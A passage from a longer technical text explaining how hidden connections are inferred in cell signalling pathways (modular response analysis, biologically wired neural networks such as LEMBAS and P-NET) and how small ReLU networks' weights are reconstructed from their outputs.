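Modular response analysis, which Boris Kholodenko and colleagues introduced in 2002, is now widely used to infer connections in cells from perturbations. It needs only steady-state measurements, which are easier to make than detailed recordings over time, but relying on them makes the method vulnerable to the kind of cancellation just described.

The method divides a pathway into modules, each a single protein or a group of molecules with one measured output, such as the amount of phosphorylated ERK. The local response rᵢⱼ is the strength of the direct link from module j to module i. It is the percentage change in the output of i for a 1 percent change in the output of j, when all other modules stay fixed and i has time to settle. Nobody can measure this in a living cell, because the other modules do not stay fixed. Experimenters can instead measure the global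 response Rᵢⱼ, the change in module i after a perturbation of module j has spread through the whole network.

Lill, Rukhlenko and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity*, set out how to get from one to the other. Suppose that perturbation j does not act directly on module i. Any change in i must then come from changes in the other modules, each multiplied by the strength of its link to i:

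Rᵢⱼ = sum over all k ≠ i of rᵢₖ·Rₖⱼ

For a network of N modules, N − 1 such perturbations give N − 1 equations for the N − 1 possible links into module i. With one selective perturbation per module, the solution for the whole network is

rᵢⱼ = −(R⁻¹)ᵢⱼ/(R⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

This has the same form as the solution in the theorem, with the measured responses R in place of the transfer function.

Consider three modules in a loop. Module 1 activates module 2 with strength 0.8, module 2 activates module 3 with strength 0.5, and module 3 inhibits module 1 with strength −0.6. There are no other links. An experimenter perturbs each module in turn, just strongly enough to raise its output by 1 if the rest of the network did not react. After the network settles, the changes are:

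| Change in | Perturbing 1 | Perturbing 2 | Perturbing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 0.81 | −0.24 | −0.48 |
| Module 2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | −0.39 |
| Module 3 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

All nine numbers differ from zero, although the network has only three links. To find the links into module 3, the experimenter uses the perturbations of modules 1 and 2:

0.32 = 0.81·r₃₁ + 0.65·r₃₂

0.40 = −0.24·r₃₁ + 0.81·r₃₂

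Up to rounding, the solution is r₃₁ = 0 and r₃₂ = 0.5. The method correctly finds no direct link from module 1 to module 3, since module 1 changes module 3 only through module 2. The same procedure recovers 0.8 and −0.6 for the other two links and zero for the rest.

### A perturbation that also hits its neighbour

Now suppose that the perturbation of module 2 isn't selective, and also acts directly on module 3 at half strength. The middle column of the table changes to −0.48, 0.61 and 0.81. If the experimenter doesn't know about the side effect, the equations for module 3 become

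0.32 = 0.81·r₃₁ + 0.65·r₃₂

0.81 = −0.48·r₃₁ + 0.61·r₃₂

The solution is now r₃₂ = 1.0 and r₃₁ = −0.4. The link from 2 to 3 comes out at twice its true strength, and 1 appears to inhibit 3 when it does not. These data can't reveal the error, because a network that really had these links, perturbed selectively, would produce exactly the same nine responses.

The error affects only the links into module 3. The links into modules 1 and 2 are still correct, because the method requires only that the perturbations used for a given module do not act on that module directly. They may act on several others at once. With exactly one perturbation per module, meeting this requirement for every module means that each perturbation must act directly on only one module, but an experimenter with more perturbations can use different ones for different modules.

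An experimenter can also correct the calculation in two ways. If the side effect is known to have half the strength of the perturbation of module 3, subtracting half of the third column from the middle column restores the selective responses. If module 1 is instead known to have no direct link to module 3, the only unknown is r₃₂, and the perturbation of module 1 alone gives its value as 0.32/0.65, or about 0.5. Perturbations therefore do not have to be selective, provided they are independent of each other and their direct effects are known. This also matters for overlapping features in neural networks. In a cell, however, the side effects of a drug are often unknown.

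### One cascade under two growth factors

PC-12 cells come from a tumour of the rat adrenal gland. Epidermal growth factor (EGF) makes them divide, and nerve growth factor (NGF) makes them develop into cells that resemble neurons. Both signals pass through RAF, MEK and ERK, but ERK activity rises only briefly after EGF and lasts much longer after NGF. According to the 2025 review *Linking signaling dynamics and cell fate decisions through single-cell imaging*, experiments comparing the two gave the first evidence that the timing of ERK activity is related to a cell's fate.

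Santos, Verveer and Bastiaens (2007), in *Growth factor-induced MAPK network topology shapes Erk response determining PC-12 cell fate*, used modular response analysis to test whether the cascade's connections differ between the two cases. They silenced one level of the cascade at a time. Because closely related proteins at each level can substitute for one another, they silenced them in pairs (Raf-1 with B-Raf, Mek1 with Mek2, and Erk1 with Erk2). They then added a growth factor and measured the phosphorylated forms of Raf-1, MEK and ERK with Western blots, which use antibodies to detect specific proteins.

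The method assumes a steady state. ERK activity is stable 15 minutes after NGF, so the team measured then. After EGF, it peaks at 5 minutes and never settles at a high level, so they measured at the peak and treated it as briefly steady. They also measured NGF responses at 5 minutes for comparison. Each condition had four independent data sets. To estimate uncertainty, they recalculated the links a million times with random errors as large as those in the measurements. The table gives the middle 68 percent of the resulting values.

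| Link | EGF, 5 minutes | NGF, 5 minutes | NGF, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF → MEK | 0.78 to 1.52 | 1.01 to 3.02 | 2.97 to 9.11 |
| MEK → ERK | 0.88 to 1.10 | 0.47 to 1.59 | 0.20 to 0.98 |
| RAF → ERK | −0.02 to 0.21 | −0.45 to 0.88 | 0.69 to 1.43 |
| ERK → MEK | −0.79 to −0.07 | −1.41 to −0.17 | −5.85 to −1.59 |
| MEK → RAF | −0.37 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.26 | −0.27 to −0.07 |
| ERK → RAF | −0.88 to −0.32 | 0.16 to 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.43 |

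The method recovered the known order of the cascade without being given it as input. The last row shows that ERK inhibited RAF after EGF but activated it after NGF. The estimated probability of negative feedback after EGF was 0.96, and the estimated probability of positive feedback after NGF was above 0.99 at both times. This difference in feedback would explain why ERK activity is brief after EGF but persists after NGF.

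Several of these links contain hidden steps. Santos and colleagues attribute ERK's negative feedback on RAF to an effect of ERK on SOS, which acts upstream of RAF and which they did not measure. The direct link from RAF to ERK after 15 minutes of NGF probably contains a hidden step too. It might come from a cross-connection with another cascade, or from B-Raf, which carries much of the NGF signal. The team silenced B-Raf but measured only the activity of Raf-1. Modular response analysis can show that a signal has bypassed the measured form of a protein, but not which molecule it went through.

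The paper's main text reports that silencing ERK raised RAF activity after EGF, as expected from negative feedback. But in the supplementary table, RAF activity fell in all four EGF experiments in which the team silenced ERK. The claim that the feedback changes sign therefore needs other evidence.

Part of that support comes from blocking MEK with a drug. Raf-1 then no longer stayed active after NGF, which suggests that something below RAF was keeping it active. Strong positive feedback can also make a system bistable, which means that it settles at either a low or a high level. The team tested this prediction by measuring ERK in about 100,000 single cells at each dose. Higher doses of EGF raised ERK activity gradually across the population, but above a threshold dose of NGF, the cells split into a group with low activity and a group with high activity. Once NGF had made ERK fully active,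 about 40 percent of the activity remained after the team switched off the NGF receptor with an inhibitor. In cells given EGF, neutralising the growth factor brought ERK activity almost to zero.

Finally, Santos and colleagues tried to swap the two cell fates. When they inhibited protein kinase C, an enzyme earlier work had linked to the positive feedback, NGF produced only brief ERK activity and the cells divided. When they activated protein kinase C and added EGF, ERK stayed active and the cells developed as they would after NGF. Activating the enzyme without a growth factor did not have this effect, so the team concluded that it enables the feedback loop but isn't part of it. Silencing RKIP, a protein that keeps RAF from activating MEK, also made cells develop in response to EGF.

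These experiments are strong evidence that the duration of ERK activity affects the cell's fate. They are less direct evidence about the wiring, because the team did not repeat the modular response analysis in the treated cells. *Temporal perturbation of ERK dynamics reveals network architecture of FGF2/MAPK signaling*, a 2019 study, examined a third growth factor, FGF2, in the same type of cell. FGF2 produced brief ERK activity in some cells and sustained activity in others. A model that combined simple negative feedback inside the cell with the way FGF2 binds outside it could account for this. The study concluded that all three growth factors wire the network differently. It also shows that some of the differences between growth factors may arise above the cascade, where measurements of RAF, MEK and ERK alone would not locate them.

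### Noise and the size of a perturbation

Modular response analysis divides by combinations of measured responses, so if noise brings one of these combinations close to zero, the estimated link becomes enormous. In *Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods*, Thomaseth, Fey and colleagues (2018) simulated a RAF-MEK-ERK cascade with negative feedback, added errors typical of Western blots, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. Errors in the global responses were close to normally distributed. The estimated links had much heavier tails. Most were reasonable, but a few were wildly wrong and some had the wrong sign.

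Larger perturbations reduce this risk. Biologists usually calculate a global response as

R ≈ 2(after − before)/(after + before)

Suppose a protein's activity falls in proportion to its amount. Removing 25 percent of the protein gives a response R of −0.29, and removing 80 percent gives −1.33. If each measurement has an error of about 10 percent, the noise in R is roughly 0.14 or less. The smaller perturbation produces a signal only twice as large as the noise, even in the protein it targets, and the responses further down the cascade may be weaker.

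In simulations by Thomaseth and colleagues, reductions of 80 percent gave the most reliable networks, ahead of reductions of 50 or 25 percent and an increase to 150 percent. In theory, small perturbations should work better, because the equations are exact only for infinitely small changes. The 80 percent reductions were the most reliable even in a model of the tumour suppressor p53 with strongly nonlinear responses, though large perturbations there shifted the typical estimate away from the true value. The team recommends running at least three replicates and averaging the responses before calculating the links. More replicates reduce the scatter but don't remove error caused by the size of the perturbation.

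That error matters most when the question is whether a link exists. Borg, Colinge and Ravel (2023), in *Modular response analysis reformulated as a multilinear regression problem*, simulated a MAPK network with six molecular forms and no noise. When they changed reaction speeds by 50 percent, the method gave clearly nonzero values to links that did not exist. Increases and decreases of the same size also gave different errors. With noise added, very small perturbations gave far worse results. An experimenter therefore has to choose a perturbation large enough to stand out from the noise and accept some false links.

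Borg and colleagues propose fitting all the replicates, along with any additional perturbations, in a single regression. Regression also gives a confidence interval for each link, and a researcher can discard links whose interval includes zero. Their proposal seems to conflict with the advice to average the replicates first, since regression had no clear advantage in the simulations by Thomaseth and colleagues. Borg and colleagues argue that regression did poorly in earlier work on three-module networks because the researchers had applied it to each replicate separately. They also found that the results improved when they specified some links known to be absent, as expected from the counting argument.

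Most applications of modular response analysis have had fewer than ten modules. *Application of modular response analysis to medium- to large-size biological systems* (Mekedem, Ravel and Colinge, 2022) applied it to two much larger datasets. In one, researchers had knocked out 61 genes one at a time under 11 conditions, and in the other they had silenced between 815 and 938 genes in each of nine human cell lines. The paper compared the inferred links with STRING, a large database of relationships between genes and proteins, and with the results of methods that use only statistical association between genes.

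The basic method did about as well as the association methods on simulated networks, and a version with an extra step for rescaling and pruning links did better. On the nine cell lines, the pruned version also scored higher than most of the other methods, but one association method, ARACNE, had almost the same median score. The cell-line test was rough because STRING is incomplete and isn't specific to any cell type. It also ignored the direction and sign of links, which are the main things that perturbations add to statistical association.

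### When one protein belongs to two modules

The calculation can fail even with perfect measurements if the modules share molecules. Active MEK has to bind to ERK to phosphorylate it, and the two temporarily form a complex that contains a protein from each module. Changing the total amount of ERK changes the number of complexes, so it also acts directly on the MEK module. This breaks the rule that perturbations used to find the links into a module must not act on it directly.

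Lill and colleagues describe an experiment by Prabakaran and colleagues in which modular response analysis gave paradoxical results. Prabakaran's team mixed purified RAF, MEK and ERK in a test tube with the enzymes that remove their phosphates. They knew what was in the tube, and the only regulatory link between the MEK and ERK modules was the activation of ERK by MEK. When they perturbed the total amount of ERK, the analysis also indicated that ERK activates MEK. When they instead perturbed the enzyme that removes phosphate from ERK, it indicated that ERK inhibits MEK.

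Complexes between MEK and ERK explain both results. In the model of this system, MEK bound to ERK cannot lose its phosphate, so more binding raises the total amount of phosphorylated MEK. Adding ERK increases binding, and phosphorylated ERK and phosphorylated MEK rise together, which looks like activation. Adding the phosphate-removing enzyme turns phosphorylated ERK back into the form that MEK binds, so phosphorylated ERK falls while phosphorylated MEK rises, which looks like inhibition. The activation is false, and although the inhibition reflects a real physical effect, the capture of MEK by its own target, ERK does not regulate MEK by modifying it.

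Lill and colleagues correct the problem by changing what counts as the output of the MEK module. They take the amount of free active MEK and add the amount bound to ERK, multiplied by a weight a:

output = free active MEK + a × bound active MEK

In the simple model, the right weight follows from the steady state. RAF activates MEK at rate k₁, and free active MEK loses its phosphate at rate k₂. Binding and release balance each other, so

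k₁ × inactive MEK = k₂ × free active MEK

Inactive MEK is whatever remains of the total after subtracting the free active and bound forms. Substituting this and rearranging gives

free active MEK + [k₁/(k₁ + k₂)] × bound active MEK = [k₁/(k₁ + k₂)] × total MEK

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on ERK. With a = k₁/(k₁ + k₂), then, no change in ERK can affect the output of the MEK module, and the false link disappears. Here is an example with 10 units of MEK and equal rates, so that a = ½:

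| Amount | Before | After adding ERK |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive MEK | 4 | 3 |
| Free active MEK | 4 | 3 |
| Active MEK bound to ERK | 2 | 4 |
| All active MEK (a = 1) | 6 | 7 |
| Free plus half of bound (a = ½) | 5 | 5 |

Free active MEK falls from 4 to 3, total active MEK rises from 6 to 7, and the weighted output stays at 5. An experimenter would therefore infer inhibition from measuring only free active MEK, but activation from measuring all active MEK.

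In practice the rates are unknown, but experimenters can measure the free and bound forms separately and repeat the calculation for many values of the weight a. Links that come only from binding change sign as a varies, whereas links that come from regulation keep their sign. In simple cascades, the binding-only links all reach zero at the same set of weights. At the right weight, experimenters can safely perturb the total amounts of the proteins, but no longer the rates k₁ and k₂.

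The correction has limits even on the simulated responses Lill and colleagues used to test it. In a three-level cascade whose second and third levels were connected by binding, they added a positive feedback from the third level to the second. The method found the feedback when it was strong, but when it was weak, binding dominated, the link changed sign as *a* varied, and the method set it to zero along with the false links. If a protein activates several others, no single set of weights removes all the binding effects. The inferred network can then still depend on which perturbations the experimenter chose, although choosing weights that minimize the binding links reduces this dependence.

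## Neural networks wired like signalling pathways

Modular response analysis needs a separate perturbation for nearly every part of a pathway, so researchers have mostly applied it to small systems. Another approach takes the connections from a database, as PathLinker does, and builds a neural network with exactly those connections. Each hidden unit stands for a protein and each weight for a known interaction. Researchers train the network on data from the two ends of the pathway, then read the hidden units as estimates for the unmeasured proteins.

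DCell, an early example from 2018, used parts of the cell larger than single proteins. According to *Technologies for whole‐cell modeling*, its network was built around 2,527 subsystems of the cell and, after training on millions of genotypes, predicted the growth of yeast mutants.

In all such networks, the designer names the units before training, and training mainly rewards accurate outputs. A unit labelled MEK can therefore take any value that helps the prediction, within the limits set by the wiring. The network may predict well even if this unit does not track the activity of MEK in the cell.

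### How LEMBAS computes a response

LEMBAS is the main example of a network with one unit per protein. Nilsson, Peters and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial neural networks enable genome-scale simulations of intracellular signaling*, designed it to predict the activity of transcription factors from the concentrations of ligands, the molecules that bind to a cell's receptors. Because signalling pathways contain feedback loops, LEMBAS is a recurrent network, which applies the same update to its units many times. If h is the list of all the units' values, the update is

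h(n+1) = σ(A·h(n) + b + x)

The table A has a weight for each known interaction and a zero for every other pair of proteins. The list x contains the ligand concentrations, and b contains a constant for each protein, which can represent its activity without a signal. All units start at zero. After 150 updates, LEMBAS multiplies the value of each transcription factor by a learned scaling factor. Only the final steady state has a biological interpretation, and the updates before it don't correspond to points in time in the cell.

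The function σ keeps each unit close to the range from 0 (inactive) to 1 (saturated):

σ(z) = z, for z between 0 and ½

σ(z) = 1 − 1/(4z), for z above ½

Below zero, σ keeps a slight slope, because training cannot revive a unit that has stopped responding to its inputs.

Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the sum of the squared error on the transcription factors and several penalties. One penalty adds the size of any negative weight on an interaction the database lists as an activation, and of any positive weight on a listed inhibition. Another makes the feedback loops settle to a steady state. A matrix describes how a small deviation from that state changes from one update to the next. The deviation dies out if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, so training penalises large eigenvalues.

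Another penalty spreads each unit's values evenly between 0 and 1 across the experimental conditions. This keeps the units active during training, but nothing in the data indicates that the activity of the real proteins is spread evenly. The hidden units' values therefore depend partly on a choice made to aid training.

### What the two ends leave open

A chain of three parts is enough to show the difficulty. A ligand L acts on a protein S, which acts on a transcription factor T. Suppose that experiments with L between 0 and ½ always find T = 0.4·L, and that nobody has measured S. Three versions of the network fit these data perfectly:

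| Version | S at L = ¼ | S at L = ½ | T at L = ½ | T at L = ½ without S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0.8·L, T = 0.5·S | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| S = 0.4·L, T = S | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| S = 0.5 − 0.8·L, T = 0.25 − 0.5·S | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

In the last version, the ligand inhibits S and S inhibits T, so S falls as the signal grows. If the database lists both interactions as activations, the sign penalty rules this version out. It does not distinguish between the other two, where S differs by a factor of two. A penalty on large weights would favour the first, but this preference comes from the training method and is not evidence about the cell.

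S rises and falls in the same pattern in both remaining versions, and both correctly imply that removing S would abolish the response. Nilsson and colleagues likewise found that training a small unbranched chain did not recover the original weights, but the unit values correlated strongly with the original ones.

### Simulated cells and real macrophages

To test LEMBAS at scale, Nilsson and colleagues built a reference model whose hidden values they knew. They based its wiring on known human interactions, chose its weights by computer, and recorded its responses to random combinations of ligands. They then trained other networks with the same wiring on the ligands and transcription factors alone. The best one predicted 1,000 new conditions with a correlation of 0.98. Its weights differed from those of the reference model, but the values of most of its hidden units correlated highly with the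 reference model's.

They also removed each of 253 internal proteins in both models under 100 conditions. The resulting changes in transcription factor activity correlated at 0.8 between the models, although the training data included no such removals. Some drop from 0.98 is expected, because each change is the difference between two predictions and contains the errors of both.

This is good evidence that a large network's inputs and outputs can largely determine its intermediate values when the wiring is correct. However, the conditions were favourable because the reference model had the same connections and the same function σ as the network trained to imitate it. A living cell does not match the network in either respect.

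For a test on real cells, the team exposed human macrophages, a type of immune cell, to 59 ligands, with and without lipopolysaccharide (LPS), a bacterial molecule that strongly activates them. The network had 1,262 units and 6,594 interactions. The data covered 74 transcription factors in 103 conditions, which gave 7,622 values to fit 7,856 adjustable weights and constants. *Protocol to infer off-target effects of drugs on cellular signaling*, which describes a later version for drugs, recommends a similar ratio, with at least 120 conditions for about 100 transcription factors and 12,000 interactions.

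The predictions had a correlation of 0.8 with the data on held-out conditions, compared with 0.19 for networks trained on shuffled conditions. The test included only ligands that also appeared in the training data. The transcription factor activities were estimates, which the team calculated from the activity of the factors' target genes.

Only about 5 percent of the proteins in the macrophage network had any data, and the team did not compare the units for the other proteins with measurements of those proteins. They simulated removing each protein and looked at the effect on RELA, a transcription factor that LPS activates. The proteins with the largest effects included TLR4, the receptor for LPS, and several known activators of RELA's pathway, such as RIPK1. This is weak support for the hidden values, because the wiring already contained the known routes from TLR4 to RELA. *A systematic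 review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* notes that researchers often present rediscovered relations as evidence for a model, even though untrained networks can also produce maps that look meaningful. The simulated effects also differed noticeably in size between training runs, which suggests that the macrophage data did not fully determine them.

LEMBAS also cannot add a connection that is missing from its database. The team deleted one important interaction, between the proteins RALGDS and RALA, and later trained an additional network on LEMBAS's errors. This network pointed to RALA and narrowed the source to five proteins. But when the team trained both networks together, as they would have to with real data, they could not find the missing interaction.

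### Why repeated training gave different answers

Differences between training runs are a more serious problem when the goal is to find which proteins matter. Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, studied this with networks that run in the opposite direction to signalling in the cell. Gene activity is the input, because single-cell sequencing can measure it. Transcription factors and signalling proteins are the hidden units, and the receptor is the output. The network predicts from a cell's gene activity whether its receptor has been stimulated. After training, the researchers calculate each hidden unit's importance from the weights of its connections.

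The method predicted well on T cells, with a median AUC of 0.984. AUC is the probability that a network scores a random stimulated cell higher than a random unstimulated one. Ordinary fully connected networks did about as well, but the best of them had 151 times as many connections.

The importances were unreliable because biological networks contain redundant routes. Suppose that two hidden units, A and B, always have the same value, and

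output = w₁·A + w₂·B

Only the sum of the two weights affects the output. One training run may end with weights of 1 and 0, and the next with 0.2 and 0.8. Fortelny and Bock simulated a network with two redundant units and found a correlation of −0.79 between the units' importances across runs, so when one unit looked important, the other tended not to.

Their remedy was dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. When A, B and the correct output are all 1 and each unit has a 10 percent chance of being dropped, weights of 1 and 0 give an average squared error of 0.1. Weights of ½ and ½ give 0.055, because losing one unit then removes only half the output. Training therefore divides the weight between the two units. In the simulation, dropout raised the correlation between their importances from −0.79 to 0.99.

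Dropout makes the answer repeatable by pushing the network toward an even split between A and B. It would give B about half the credit even if the cell sent its signal only through A, while B happened to carry the same information. Only perturbing A or B could distinguish this case from one where the cell uses both, because the training data are consistent with either.

Fortelny and Bock also applied dropout to the input genes. Without it, hidden units connected to several informative genes had no clear advantage over units connected to just one.

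A different problem comes from the wiring, since a protein with many connections tends to get a high importance whatever the data. To measure this effect, the researchers trained the same network on artificial control inputs in which every gene predicted the output equally well. Any differences in importance then came from the wiring, so the researchers used these importances as a baseline for those from real data.

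On the T cell data, 10 percent dropout raised the median correlation of importances between runs from 0.737 to 0.912, while the AUC hardly changed (from 0.984 to 0.982). After the correction for wiring, the important proteins included known regulators of T cell activation, such as RELA and the kinase MAPK14. But the corrected list omits the T cell receptor and the kinase ZAP70, although the signal has to pass through them. All routes meet at these two proteins, so they received the highest possible importance from both real and control data. The researchers left a comparison with measured protein phosphorylation to future work.

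### Retraining a cancer model fifty times

Most developers of similar networks had not run these checks. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) reviewed 25 models and found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly, and only one whose developers had compared its interpretations with those of networks trained on shuffled labels.

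Esser-Skala and Fortelny then examined P-NET, a prominent model that predicts from a tumour's genetic changes whether a prostate cancer has spread. Its hidden units represent 9,229 genes and 3,073 biological pathways, arranged in six layers, and its training data came from 1,013 patients. The published importance scores for these units came from a single set of random starting weights. They trained P-NET 50 more times with other starting weights, and all the copies predicted about as well as the original. Many units kept similar importance scores, but a significant number did not. In layers 5 and 6, the unit that ranked first in the published model ranked only second in the new copies. For DTox, a model of drug toxicity, the correlation of importance scores between copies ranged from 0.98 to −0.98.

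Agreement between copies does not make an importance correct either. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that the genetic data no longer predicted which cancers had spread, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance. The importances were still reproducible across copies, and their correlation with the importances from real labels was 0.48. Much of the agreement therefore came from the wiring.

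Subtracting the shuffled-label scores changed the interpretation of individual genes. The androgen receptor gene, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, stayed far above its baseline, while TP53, a gene involved in many cancers and pathways, fell below its own. The researchers also trained P-NET on four types of cancer separately. Correlations between the importance scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it, so the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. No independent measurement of the hidden units was available to check whether the scores are correct.

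### Accurate predictions from random wiring

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, tested whether biological wiring helps prediction, as one might expect if it forced the hidden units to take on their intended roles. In 15 published models, they replaced the biological pathway information with random associations, kept the number of connections the same, and trained each version 20 times. The random versions did as well as the originals in 12 cases and significantly better in three.

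Networks with random wiring still found disease genes. In DeepKEGG, a cancer model, 21 of the 100 most important features had known links to tumours with the original wiring, and 20 of the top 100 did with random wiring. The input features are real genes in both versions, so a network can identify the useful ones even when random wiring makes the pathway names on its hidden units wrong. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that hidden units in the original models may also mix several unrelated signals, as in superposition.

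Many of these models only group genes into pathways, so the result may not extend to networks wired protein by protein. Fortelny and Bock found that shuffling the connections of their T cell network generally made its predictions worse. But before the correction for wiring, known T cell regulators had high importance about as often in the shuffled networks as in the real one.

### Tests of the hidden units

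Two recent studies of LEMBAS get closer to testing what happens inside the network. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, added 100 false interactions at random and checked whether training shrank their weights. They trained 50 networks for each combination of three datasets and three strengths of the penalty on large weights. In seven of the nine combinations, the false interactions ended up with smaller weights than the database interactions.

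Both failures occurred with the 59-ligand macrophage data, and one was the setting that predicted those data best. Choosing the most accurate network would therefore have selected one that relied on false interactions as much as on documented ones. In simulated data with known weights, networks that suppressed false interactions more strongly tended to have more accurate weights overall, but the correlation was modest (0.38 in absolute value). Changing the form of the weight penalty also shifted the learned weights considerably, with little effect on accuracy.

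The other study added measurements from the middle of the network. *Zero-shot prediction of drug responses using biologically informed neural networks* (Antonopoulos, Nordenstorm and Nilsson, 2026) trained LEMBAS on phosphorylation sites measured in human breast cells after stimulation with EGF. The prediction for each site could depend only on the unit for the protein that carries that site. The training data also included three of four inhibitors, and the network had to predict how the fourth would change phosphorylation at the sites.

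After the team subtracted the effect of EGF, the best correlation was 0.79, for an inhibitor of the protein PTPN11. For three of the four drugs, the network did better than both the average response to the other drugs and a fully connected version of the same network. The two versions differ in their number of connections as well as their biology, so this comparison doesn't rule out Caranzano and colleagues' explanation. Ten networks with different starting weights gave correlations within 0.01 of each other, so the result was much more stable than LEMBAS's simulated protein removals in macrophages.

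Passigan and Kellis (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling*, tested separately whether their explanation of a network described the network and whether it described cells. The network, whose units represent genes, uses gene activity before and after a knockout to identify which gene was knocked out. It can also suggest knockouts that might produce a desired change. When the researchers deleted connections from the trained network, the effects on its suggestions tended to match the importance they had calculated for those connections, which confirms that the explanation describes the network. For cells, they compared the network's suggestions with existing knockout experiments, and 10 of 17 met their criterion for support. On unfamiliar cell lines, a simpler model without connections between genes identified the knocked-out gene slightly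 more accurately.

Of these studies, the one by Antonopoulos and colleagues comes closest to checking hidden units against the proteins they are named after. But it uses a small additional network, which can learn nonlinear relationships, to convert each unit's value into predictions for its protein's phosphorylation sites. A unit's value could therefore fall as its protein becomes more active, and the additional network could reverse the direction in its predictions. A stricter test would withhold all measurements of certain proteins during training, then compare those measurements with the unconverted values of the proteins' units.

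## Small neural networks reconstructed from their outputs

Checking a hidden unit in LEMBAS requires measuring the protein it represents. Checking is simpler when the unknown system is itself a neural network, because its hidden units have exact values that researchers can compare with the reconstruction unit by unit. They have recovered almost all the weights of some small networks from outputs alone. A copy with the right weights computes the right hidden values on every input, but knowing all the weights is not enough to determine what those values mean.

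Most of this work concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, the kind of hidden unit in the small XOR network.

### One input and two hidden units

A ReLU stays at zero while its weighted total is negative and rises in a straight line once the total is positive. The network's output therefore has a kink, a sudden change of slope, where a unit switches on or off. Here is a network with one input x and two hidden units:

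a = max(0, 2x − 2)

b = max(0, 3 − x)

output = 2a + 3b

| x | a | b | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

Suppose an experimenter knows there are two hidden units but sees only x and the output. The slope of the output is −3 below x = 1, 1 between x = 1 and x = 3, and 4 above x = 3. The output has kinks at x = 1, where the slope rises by 4, and at x = 3, where it rises by 3.

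A unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v changes the slope by v·|w|. The first kink could therefore come from 4·max(0, x − 1), which is on to the right of the kink, or from 4·max(0, 1 − x), which is on to the left. The second kink leaves the same choice. The slope of −3 on the far left settles both, because it is what the second unit alone would produce if it were on there. The reconstruction is

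output = 4·max(0, x − 1) + 3·max(0, 3 − x)

The recovered network matches every row of the table, but its first unit is always half of a, with an outgoing weight twice as large. No output could reveal this difference, because halving a ReLU's total input and doubling its output leaves the network's function unchanged. Reordering the units also leaves it unchanged. When researchers say they have recovered a network's weights, they mean up to this kind of rescaling and reordering. Neither change matters much to someone looking for hidden intermediates, since each recovered unit still switches on at the same inputs as the original.

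Sometimes the outputs leave a larger ambiguity. These two networks agree for every x:

output = 3·max(0, 1 − x) + 3·max(0, x − 3)

output = 3·max(0, x − 1) + 3·max(0, 3 − x) − 6

At x = 2, both hidden units are off in the first network and on in the second. The experimenter could not determine which is the case, even with unlimited queries of perfect precision. This ambiguity depends on the two slope changes being exactly equal, so a small change to one of the weights would remove it.

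### From one layer to the next

With several inputs, a unit switches along a boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. An experimenter who has found a point x on the boundary can compare the output there with the outputs a small step Δ to either side:

f(x + Δ) + f(x − Δ) − 2f(x)

Units that don't switch contribute nothing to this sum, because their changes in the two directions cancel. In the one-input example, at x = 1 and with a step of 0.1, the sum is 6.1 + 6.3 − 12 = 0.4, which is the slope change of 4 times the step, with no contribution from unit b. Steps along different inputs give the relative sizes of the unit's weights on those inputs, and a step along two inputs at once shows whether their weights have the same sign. Measurements at one kink can therefore give all of a first-layer unit's incoming weights, up to a common factor.

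The boundary of a first-layer unit is straight, while the boundary of a deeper unit bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier one. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, three units in the first layer and two in the second. The units' boundaries divide the plane into 18 regions, and the output is linear within each. The boundary of one second-layer unit follows the line x + y = 0 until it reaches the point (1, −1), where another first-layer unit, max(0, x − y − 2), switches on. The boundary then continues along x − 3y = 4. Given the first layer's weights, this new direction is possible only if the second-layer unit's weight on the newly active unit is −2 times its weight on the unit that was already on; the actual weights are −4 and 2.

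Once the first layer is known, the experimenter can calculate its values for any input and move on to the second layer, whose inputs are now known. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as peeling off one layer at a time. Any error in an early layer carries over into all later ones.

According to Liu and colleagues, one of two reasons earlier attempts had stalled at about the third hidden layer was a shortage of active units. If only two first-layer units are on for some input, small changes to that input can move the later layers in only two independent ways. If three second-layer units are on, those two independent changes aren't enough to work out a third-layer unit's three weights on them. The same shortage of independent perturbations makes the wiring of a linear system unrecoverable in Gonçalves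 and Warnick's theorem. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6 percent of the kinks gave a unique answer. But different kinks of the same unit occur at inputs where different earlier units are on, so each kink rules out different possibilities. Combining the kinks in pairs let the team use at least 90 percent of them.

The other reason was that kinks from deeper layers can look like kinks from the layer under study. Two kinks from the same deeper unit may even give consistent weights and so appear to confirm each other. Liu and colleagues filter out the deeper kinks partly by checking where the boundary bends. If it bends somewhere that the layers recovered so far cannot explain, the unit must lie deeper in the network.

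### Networks with eight hidden layers

Liu and colleagues tested the complete method on three networks, each with eight hidden layers. One classified small photographs, and the other two worked with images of handwritten digits.

| | Photographs, 8 units per layer | Digits, 8 units per layer | Digits, 16 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights recovered | 99.90% | 99.68% | Stopped at layer 7 |
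| Share of the input space covered | 73% | 75% | |
| Largest relative error on that share | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | |
| Queries | About 930 million | About 300 million | |
| Computing time | About 19.5 hours | Under 2 hours | |
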